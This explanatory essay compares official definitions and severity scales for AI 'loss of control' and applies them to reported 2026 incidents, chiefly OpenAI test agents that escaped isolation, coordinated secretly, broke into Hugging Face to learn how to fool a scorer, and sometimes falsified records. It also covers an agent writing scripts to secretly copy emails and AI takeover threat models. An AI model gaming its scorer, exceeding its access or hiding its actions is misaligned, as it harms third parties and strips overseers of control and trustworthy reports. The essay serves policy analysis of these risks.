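The EU Code covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the full definition, which also lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The definition doesn't specify how long the loss must last or whether anyone must be harmed.

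SB 53 refers to loss of control in two places without defining control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cases where a "frontier model" (one of the largest and most advanced models) evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to large-scale harm. Its list of incidents that developers must report includes losing control of a frontier model if someone is hurt.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda, is the most inclusive of these texts. Casper and Mindermann led the writing, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and the document updates a 2025 edition. It keeps the "no clear path" test and states that people can lose control by passively giving it up as well as by having AI systems take it.

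| Text | What people lose | Over what | Must recovery be impossible? | Must harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | The ability to oversee, adjust or halt AI | One or more general-purpose systems | No, but there is no clear way back | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Control by anyone | One or more general-purpose systems | Impossible or extremely costly | No |
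| EU Code | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down | A model | No | Not under the definition itself |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Control by the developer or user | A frontier model | No | Yes, on a large scale |
| SB 53, reportable incident | Control, without a definition | A frontier model | No | Yes, but one injury is enough |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Human control | Advanced AI systems | No, but there is no clear way back | No |

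None of these definitions requires an AI system to dominate the world or humanity as a whole to lose its influence. Even an irreversible loss of control could be fairly harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* compares it to computer viruses, which have spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. People might never get rid of a self-copying AI agent that did little more than use up spare computing power, but they would still run the world. So people could irreversibly lose control of particular systems without being permanently disempowered, which would mean irreversibly losing influence over humanity's future.

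### "Reliably direct" and "no clear path"

AI systems already fail to follow directions. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a philosophy professor who was using it. No one intended either result. If directing a model reliably means getting it to do what its operators want nearly every time, neither company managed it, although both could still have switched their chatbots off.

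The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses failures like these separately, as reliability problems, and does not count them as loss of control. AI systems could cause a loss of control in the report's sense only if they had much greater abilities and used them to undermine oversight. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems could not yet do this.

How much the EU definition covers depends partly on the word "reliably". A model that follows 99.9% of its instructions and receives a million a day fails to follow a thousand of them. That might be reliable enough for writing poems but not for running a power station.

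The other ambiguous word is "or". When we say that an injured person has lost the ability to walk or stand, we usually mean that they can do neither. On that reading, people lose control of a model only if they can't direct it, modify it or shut it down. A chatbot that ignores its instructions but has a working off switch would not count as a loss of control. On the other reading, losing any one of the three abilities is enough, so the definition is very broad.

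The two definitions lead to different conclusions about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that has published such a model cannot shut down all the copies. On the broader reading, humans may therefore have lost the ability to shut down the model as soon as a few thousand people have downloaded it, even if every copy does exactly what its user asks. Under the test in the *International AI Safety Report*, they have not lost control, because someone still controls each copy.

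The definitions disagree in the same way about a contained incident, in which AI agents act outside their authorisation for several days before their operators stop them. The operators could not reliably direct the agents during those days, so the incident would probably count as loss of control under the EU definition. It would not count under either edition of the international report if the operators had a workable plan to stop the agents throughout. Under SB 53, it would not be a reportable loss of control unless the agents injured someone.

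The EU definition is easier to defend as a description of what developers should look for than as a description of a catastrophe. It defines a category of risk, so a developer can put a chatbot's unauthorised discounts in that category and still conclude that the risk is trivial. The Code's chapter on safety and security also applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which in EU law means roughly that they could affect society on a large scale. A definition that applied only once the loss had become irreversible would be useless to developers, who are supposed to assess the risk before release.

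That still leaves developers to decide what counts as reliable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the EU Code nor SB 53 defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight. For AI used inside a company, it proposes that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to internal code. Including the ability to reverse changes is useful because a working off switch doesn't guarantee that people can recover. If an AI system has planted 300 hidden flaws in a company's software, engineers may be able to shut it down in a second and still need a year to find the flaws.

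### What developers have to do

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of models with systemic risk must identify, assess, reduce and report risks throughout a model's life. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these developers must always assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must improve its safeguards and assess the model again until the risk is acceptable.

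Even a European developer that thinks a takeover unlikely must therefore assess whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down its model, and what it would do about that risk. This matters in Late warning, where rival developers will soon release systems that nobody knows how to align. In that scenario no AI is out of control yet, so a law that applied only after people had lost control would come too late. An obligation to reduce the risk before release could still change the outcome, provided it covers the rivals and someone enforces it.

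California relies mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers have to:

- publish a framework that sets out how they measure and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days
- publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, including an assessment of its catastrophic risks
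- send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models every three months

The requirement about internal use matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before selling it, and people may lose control of it during that time.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A model that evaded its developer's control 100 times and seriously injured one person each time would not meet this threshold. Neither would a slow loss of human influence over 30 years, because it involves no single incident.

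SB 53 requires developers to plan for disasters, but it also requires them to report much smaller failures, some of which may be early signs of a disaster. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, developers must report a loss of control that results in injury. They have 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death. They must also report a model that deliberately evades their safeguards.

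### Why a regulator might prefer a low threshold

A regulator who had to prove that an AI system could dominate the world would probably act too late, because the evidence might become conclusive only when the system was strong enough to resist regulation. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but if they wait until the risk is clear, they may not have time to prepare. According to the report, waiting would be most dangerous if AI advanced very quickly and AI systems were good at appearing better behaved than they were.

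A low threshold is also easier to apply. Inspectors can check whether an off switch works, who has permission to use it and whether a model obeyed its last thousand instructions, but they cannot test whether a system could defeat every army or whether humanity could recover a century later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests other factors that people can examine in advance, including how critical the systems connected to the AI are, what the AI can reach (such as the internet or cloud computing) and what its operators permit it to do. A customer service chatbot and an agent with access to a company's servers might run on the same model, but the agent has far more opportunity to escape control.

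The right threshold depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. Suppose a risk assessment costs $200,000 and might prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. The assessment is worth its cost if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the disaster. If crossing the threshold instead meant withdrawing the model, at a cost of $200 million, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 5. A definition suitable for deciding who must fill in a report may therefore be a poor one for deciding which models to ban.

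This gives lawmakers a reason to use several thresholds, as California does. It doesn't imply that everything above the lowest threshold resembles an existential catastrophe, and critics worry that using the term so broadly could make it meaningless.

### Control as the ability to set and achieve goals

Most official definitions concern control *over AI*. Chin and colleagues think this leaves out what people want control for. People could control every AI system in the world and still fail to get what they need, just as a farmer with a great harvest will go hungry if he can't cook. They therefore define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to reliably achieve them.

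The qualifications rule out several kinds of false control. Nobody controls whether the sun rises, since it will rise whatever anyone does. Someone who wants to win the lottery and happens to win was not in control either, because they could not have won reliably. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the exact meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the people setting the goal and the circumstances, so their definition shares some of the vagueness of the EU's.

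Control can belong to a person, a company, a government or even a loose community such as mathematicians. Whoever has it must meet four conditions.

- *Setting goals.* They can choose goals and change them when circumstances change. A parliament that can no longer agree on anything has lost this ability.
- *A control loop.* They can find out what is happening, decide what to do and act, repeating these steps until they reach the goal. A central bank with false inflation figures has a broken loop, even if it still sets interest rates.
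- *Requisite variety.* They have enough ways of responding to deal with whatever gets in their way. The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.
- *Goal alignment.* The parts of the organisation work towards its overall goals and do not undermine one another. A sales department that makes promises the engineers can't keep fails this condition.

AI can interfere with each of these without having goals of its own. For example, a court might be able to properly examine 500 pieces of evidence a month and usually receive 400. If people use AI to forge evidence and the court receives 2,000 pieces a month, it can properly examine only a quarter of them. It then lacks the requisite variety to find the truth reliably. The judges have lost some control, but no AI system has gained any, and each forger's AI may have done exactly what its user asked.

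The paper's most useful point is that control can disappear without anyone taking it, as it does when a crowd panics and nobody can get to the exit. Someone who imagines control as a fixed quantity will look for the AI system that took it, even when none did. Humanity's share of influence, *H*/(*H* + *A*), can also stay the same during this kind of loss. If human influence fell from 80 to 40 while AI influence fell from 20 to 10, the human share would still be 80%, although people could do only half as much.

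Under this definition, people can also lose control of a small goal while keeping control of a larger one, as a company does when it cancels a failed product and stays profitable. Conversely, each of the 100 firms that removed their safety checks could reach its own target for the year, while the owners of all 100 had no way to reach the outcome they preferred. To say whether "we" have lost control, we have to specify who "we" are and which goals we mean.

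One objection is that nobody ever had this kind of control. Chin and colleagues discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who call control a fantasy and argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. The reply is that Watson and Brezovec still recommend observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, which is much of what Chin and colleagues mean by control. This seems right, since a government can't make its citizens have more children by ordering it, but may be able to raise the birth rate through taxes and childcare, and could lose that ability.

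Another difficulty is that people can keep achieving their goals by giving up the difficult ones. Suppose AI systems gradually persuade everyone to want only entertainment, which the systems supply reliably. People would be in excellent control if control were measured simply by counting the goals they achieve. Chin and colleagues avoid this result by treating it as a failure when people replace productive goals with unproductive ones. Judging which goals are productive, however, requires a view about what a good human life involves.

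A loss of control in this sense is not necessarily a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues say such losses have happened for a long time and do not require AI anywhere near superintelligence. One of their examples is a Dutch system that wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud, which was serious for the applicants but did not threaten humanity's future. The definition helps to explain how people lose control, but identifying an existential catastrophe also requires a test of scale and permanence.

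### The automated economy under each definition

In the automated economy, AI systems run competing firms and states while people own property and live well. The EU definition would have to be applied to each model separately. If each model follows its owners' directions, the owners have not lost control of any of them, even if competition between the firms leads the whole economy to an outcome nobody wants. But the owners have probably lost the ability to direct the models reliably if the models respond to every unprofitable order with a persuasive report on why it is impractical.

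The 2025 edition of the international report can cover the case as a "passive" loss of control. In this form, people delegate important decisions to AI systems too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push them to delegate more than they would like. But the report's definition requires no clear way back, so an economy that its owners could return to human managers within a few years would not qualify.

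A footnote in the 2026 edition excludes passive loss of control from the main discussion, though a chapter on personal autonomy covers parts of it. The main discussion therefore applies to the automated economy only if the systems actively undermine human control. It does not cover an economy of perfectly obedient machines, however dependent on them people become.

Casper and Mindermann's version fits the case best. Besides passive loss, it mentions gradual changes through which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and it cites *Gradual Disempowerment*. It still requires that there be no clear way back, so it distinguishes an economy that people have merely delegated to AI from one they can't recover.

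The automated economy isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 as long as people continue to live well. There is no incident, nobody has died, and a model that a firm deliberately put in charge can hardly be said to have evaded the firm's control. If the systems later stopped supplying food, SB 53 might apply, but by then the people responsible for enforcing it could have lost the power to do so.

According to Chin and colleagues, whether people have control depends on what they are trying to do. They may have excellent control over where they live and how they spend their days, but none over what the economy produces or which risks it takes. People could lose specific powers, such as the power to close a dangerous factory, raise a tax or ban a product and have the decision take effect. Governments can do these things today, at least some of the time, and people could later check whether they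 still can. It would be an exaggeration to say that people had lost control of the world economy, since nobody controlled all of it before AI either.

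## Degrees of loss of control, tested on real incidents

Official definitions of loss of control cover everything from a model that ignores instructions to AI that nobody can ever stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), divides this range into three degrees.

- *Deviation.* An AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can stop it fairly easily. For example, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
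- *Bounded loss of control.* An AI system causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
- *Strict loss of control.* The damage is permanent and as severe as it could be, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues think only bounded and strict cases should be called loss of control. If officials used the term for every chatbot error, people might stop taking the larger danger seriously.

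### How the degrees get their boundaries

The three degrees depend on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including both stopping the AI and halting whatever it has started. For instance, if an AI released a virus that caused a pandemic, switching off the AI would not end the pandemic.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to find out what scenarios writers on AI risk have in mind. They found 40 that explained in detail how events would unfold and fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They based half of these estimates on published figures for similar events and half on their own rough calculations.

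Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve failures of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

The lower boundary comes from a risk assessment that the US government carried out in 2011. It treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Anything cheaper is a deviation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, which Stix and colleagues place at $550 trillion for illustration. They convert dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

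score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

For $1.4 billion, this is 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62.

| Damage | Score | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | Bottom of the scale |
| $23 million | 50 | Halfway up the scale |
| $1.4 billion | 62 | Boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control |
| $30 billion | 71 | Cheapest of the 12 scenarios |
| $550 trillion | 100 | Human extinction |

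Because the scale is logarithmic, multiplying the damage by ten adds only about 7 points. The $550 trillion assigned to extinction is about 390,000 times the $1.4 billion in damage that scores 62, so a score of 62 is much further from extinction than it may look.

### What the price leaves out

Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation. Even the least damaging one does about 21 times the damage needed to count as bounded. Stix and colleagues infer that writers use "loss of control" only for large events. That may be true, but people who write scenarios about the future of AI have little reason to describe small failures, such as an unwanted grocery order, so these would be rare in this literature whatever the term meant.

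The scenarios also can't show that $1.4 billion is the right boundary. The same US assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Using that figure, adjusted for inflation in the same way, would lower the boundary to a score of about 55, but all 12 scenarios would stay in the same categories. They would also stay in the same categories if the boundary were $20 billion. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries is exact.

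A more serious problem is that they use one economic estimate for both axes. They reason that harm usually costs more the longer it lasts, and that few of the scenarios describe persistence in any detail. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but think the two are close enough for the events they plotted. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the persistence axis adds no information.

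A power cut that does $50 billion of damage in two days and then ends would score 73 for persistence. A self-copying AI agent that nobody can ever remove, and that does $10 million of damage a year, or $200 million in its first 20 years, would score only 56 even though it is permanent. It would also count as a deviation, even though deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. Measuring how long people need to stop the harm would avoid this, though for an imagined event that figure would also be a guess.

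Stix and colleagues set the boundary of strict loss of control at existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. Permanent disempowerment would seem to qualify, but they leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain, so extinction is the only outcome that illustrates the category. They also note that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 scenarios because it is unusually easy to price.

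Leaving out disempowerment is understandable, since their method could hardly handle it. An economy that people no longer control might produce more each year than the one it replaced. The economic damage from disempowerment would then be zero or negative, even if people could never regain control.

### A scale of warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has a scale that doesn't depend on money. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators of a possible loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The warning level depends on where people observe these indicators, how often, and in what combinations.

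| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
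| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes level 3 from level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 3 they can intervene and correct the system's course, but at level 4 they may start to lose that ability.

This scale can register a dangerous pattern before it does much harm, which a measure of monetary cost cannot. But it combines several criteria that may point to different levels. An AI system could show four indicators at once in a laboratory test and be easy to switch off. The number of indicators would suggest level 4, the setting would suggest level 1, and the ease of stopping it would rule out anything above level 3. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not say which level the world had reached when they published the scale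 in February 2026. Five months later, an incident very similar to this example occurred.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

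Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
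| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team starts to repair the affected system |
| 8 July | After the repairs, agents in the new test set up another message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents gain further access to OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and discloses its role |

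OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found them, so the break-in gained them nothing.

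The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. According to OpenAI, they obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

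OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

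### How far did control fail?

The break-in was almost certainly a deviation if judged by cost. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, 80,000 Hours describes the 2026 incidents as having done no significant damage so far, and the known harm to Hugging Face appears to be far below $1.4 billion. The total might be higher if it included OpenAI's response, which was to quarantine the research model and delay its largest training runs. At an illustrative $200 million a week, a seven-week delay would bring the total to $1.4 billion. The break-in would then count as bounded loss of control because OpenAI responded cautiously.

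"Easy to contain" fits less well. OpenAI could stop the tests once it noticed what was happening, but it noticed only 11 days after the agents set up the new message board and 68 days after the first note in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The ability to stop a system is of little use until people know they have a reason to, so a good measure of persistence would include the time people take to notice a problem as well as the time they take to fix it.

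The incident belongs at level 3 on the warning scale if judged by reversibility, though level 4 is defensible if judged by the number of indicators. The agents acquired resources without permission, and they coordinated in ways that bypassed human control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count as manipulation. They also tried to look as if they had solved their tasks honestly, which resembles scheming, although their target was an automatic scorer and not a person. However, the incident began in a controlled evaluation, the setting associated with level 1.

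Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure. This is a fair description of the period before 19 July. The incident can still be called a deviation, because Stix and colleagues measure the damage to society, while Russell is describing who controlled the computers.

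### What would have made it worse

The incident would have been much more persistent if some agents had kept running where OpenAI could not find them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the public evidence is consistent with this having happened after 12 July, according to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*. Outsiders therefore can't rule it out, but his argument doesn't show that it is likely. The independent investigation does not settle the question because it covered events only up to 13 July and did not examine how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems.

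Better concealment would also have made recovery harder. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied were interested in altering those records, and about 7% falsified something, though the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. If the agents had learned to rewrite their past records, OpenAI might never have reconstructed what they did. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and agents based on that model had taken part in the incident. They noticed no specific case of the model misleading them, but Platformer quotes them as saying they cannot rule it out.

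A more severe incident would have required different targets or more capable agents. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage of $300 billion would score 78, well within the range for bounded loss of control.

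Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is estimating the share of the steps towards a takeover that the agents completed, not the probability of a takeover, because the remaining steps could be much harder. But even an incident that does little damage can show that several obstacles to a takeover are weaker than people thought, which neither a price nor a damage report would measure.

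OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in. These tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system with hindsight, so its ability to catch this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

### Other incidents in 2026

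Anthropic's models also broke into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* (Molige, 2026) distinguishes these incidents from OpenAI's because Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's agents circumvented their isolation. All three look like deviations. A company can correct a faulty test set-up once it finds the mistake, but agents that look for ways out may find a new one after the first is closed.

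YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal Australian government server. Australia began a forensic investigation. From what is known, this was also a deviation. It would have been worse if the agent had altered records that officials rely on, such as benefit payments or medical files, and nobody had noticed for months.

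On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, the lawsuit mentions at least 80 incidents and accuses the company of testing its agents without adequate safeguards. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large developer faces similar risks. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

Eighty deviations do not automatically amount to one bounded loss of control, but the costs of small failures can add up. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may turn out to be trivial, but if 20,000 cost $70,000 each, the total would be $1.4 billion, even though no single incident came near the boundary. The warning scale handles this better because a pattern of incidents across different uses raises the warning level regardless of what each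 incident costs.

Some incidents cause no damage. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, but they were still evidence of what it might do, much as a near miss between two aircraft is evidence about air traffic control.

People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. When outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. According to IBTimes UK, investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. Anyone using a scale of lost control therefore needs evidence that an AI system was involved before rating how serious the loss was.

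### The imagined cases on the same scales

A contained incident, in which operators stop unauthorised agents within days, counts as a deviation unless the damage is enormous. The July break-in closely resembles a contained incident, except in how long OpenAI took to notice it.

Late warning has no score, because the rival developers have not yet released their dangerous systems and nobody has suffered harm. Stix and colleagues call what comes next a "state of vulnerability", which society enters once AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think society will probably reach this state if commercial and strategic pressures continue unchecked. Even perfectly aligned systems could then malfunction, so people would have to keep preventing a disaster indefinitely.

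Conquest would count as strict loss of control if it destroyed humanity's long-term potential, but if the AI seized power and kept the economy growing, the harm would be hard to quantify. It would also be hard to quantify in Settlement, where people flourish on 1% of all resources, and in the automated economy, where they live well while AI systems run every firm and state.

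## Whether the wider concepts dilute the idea of AI catastrophe

Permanent disempowerment, gradual disempowerment and loss of control all apply to slow or multipolar scenarios that decisive strategic advantage leaves out, but they can also apply to outcomes much milder than extinction. Critics can object that these concepts cover too much, that nobody can tell where they begin to apply, or that they distract from the problems that matter most. These objections rest on different premises, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

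### Too many outcomes under one name

The argument from breadth runs roughly as follows.

1. People give AI catastrophe special priority because they have in mind something like extinction, which kills everyone and allows no recovery.
2. The wider concepts also cover outcomes that people survive, and some in which they live well.
3. Not all of these outcomes deserve the same priority as extinction.
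4. Calling them all catastrophes therefore gives the milder ones a priority they don't deserve.

A low threshold for catastrophe can make it seem almost inevitable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so this figure is only illustrative.

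But a "catastrophic" outcome here could mean a million deaths (one person in 8,000) or $100 billion in losses. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it could also mean civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM contrasts the result with an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. The two figures are compatible because they concern very different events.

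Definitions of loss of control vary just as widely. Stix and colleagues quote the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose definition includes AI that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. A chatbot that orders the wrong groceries might meet this definition, unless its closing words about harm to humanity apply to every behavior it lists. At the other extreme, the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report on AI security, reserves the term for AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

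Breadth is a bigger problem if catastrophe is defined as lost influence. A farm labourer in 1300 had no say in the law, and a voter today has almost no chance of deciding a national election. If having no influence over civilisation is a catastrophe, most people throughout history have lived in one. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) mentions a related objection to the claim that highly competent AI systems with bad goals would take control of the future. The objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so anyone who accepts the reasoning has to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

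The reply to the charge of dilution is that the wider concepts concern humanity's influence as a whole, not each person's. A labourer without a vote still had human rulers who depended on his work, and his descendants eventually won the vote. Corporations need human staff and customers, and governments can dissolve them. AI systems that replaced rulers, workers and customers would remove all these checks.

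Defenders of the wider concepts can also require that a loss be permanent, affect nearly everyone and destroy most of the future's value. The labourer's lack of power is not permanent. A permanent dictatorship in one small country does not affect nearly everyone, and a secure settlement in which both humans and AI systems flourish does not destroy most of the future's value. A $100 billion loss normally meets none of these conditions.

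These conditions exclude the mild outcomes, but they don't create a sharp boundary. A precise rule could require less than a 5% chance of recovery, more than 95% of people affected and more than half of the expected value lost. But it would count a world with a 4% chance of recovery and exclude an otherwise identical world with a 6% chance. The third condition also requires a view about what makes the future valuable, which is where people disagree most.

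Decisive strategic advantage needs a similar condition to count as a catastrophe, because a benevolent government could hold one and do no harm. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already includes outcomes that people survive, so counting them is not new. Critics who accept that definition have to object to including particular outcomes, such as one where people lose influence but live comfortably.

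A milder outcome can also matter more than extinction if it is likely enough. Imagine a 3% chance of extinction, which destroys all of the future's value, and a separate 20% chance of disempowerment that destroys 30% of it. The expected losses are 3% and 6%, so someone who considered only extinction would miss two thirds of the problem. But if a newspaper reported a "23% chance of existential catastrophe", readers who took this to mean extinction would overestimate the expected loss by a factor of more than 2.5.

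### Is decisive strategic advantage easier to test?

A critic who argues from vagueness assumes that a concept helps with decisions only if people can tell when it applies. Decisive strategic advantage seems to meet this standard, because an actor either could dominate the world or could not. "Meaningful influence" and "a realistic way back" seem to fail it, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether those phrases apply. The critic concludes that the older concept is the better guide to action.

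However, a clear definition doesn't necessarily provide a practical test. An AI takeover would show that a system could dominate the world, but too late for the answer to be useful. To find out beforehand, people would have to predict the result of an unprecedented conflict with an opponent that might be hiding its abilities. People often make wrong predictions even about ordinary wars. In February 2022, many Western officials expected Russian forces to capture Kyiv within days.

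Even a failed takeover would leave a lot of doubt about how strong the system had been. Suppose observers think it equally likely that a system has a 10% or a 60% chance of winning. If it tries and fails, they should still put the probability that its chance was 60% at about 31%. Decisive strategic advantage also has borderline cases of its own, because its definition doesn't specify how likely victory has to be before an advantage is "sufficient".

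Evaluators can test some of the skills that a takeover would require, such as breaking into computer networks. They can also test parts of human influence, for example by checking whether a company obeys a court order. People use their influence all the time, so they have a chance to notice when it stops working. It is harder to establish that a loss of influence is permanent, as the wider concepts require, because that means forecasting what people will be able to do much later.

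A concept with a vague boundary can still have clear cases. There is no exact minute at which day becomes night, but noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Similarly, people clearly have some influence if they vote to ban a product and it disappears from the shops, and clearly have none if every institution ignores whatever they decide.

Even extinction has borderline cases. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if all humans had replaced themselves with digital emulations of their minds. It reports that Critch still reserves "existential risk" for extinction, which has fewer borderline cases.

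Vagueness is a bigger problem for predictions. Someone who forecasts "loss of control by 2030" could claim to be right because a chatbot disobeyed its user, or say that humanity had lost control without anybody noticing. Grace and Young report a similar objection to the argument that AI is dangerous because it will have "large impacts". Continued electricity production has large impacts too, but people don't regard electricity companies as an existential risk.

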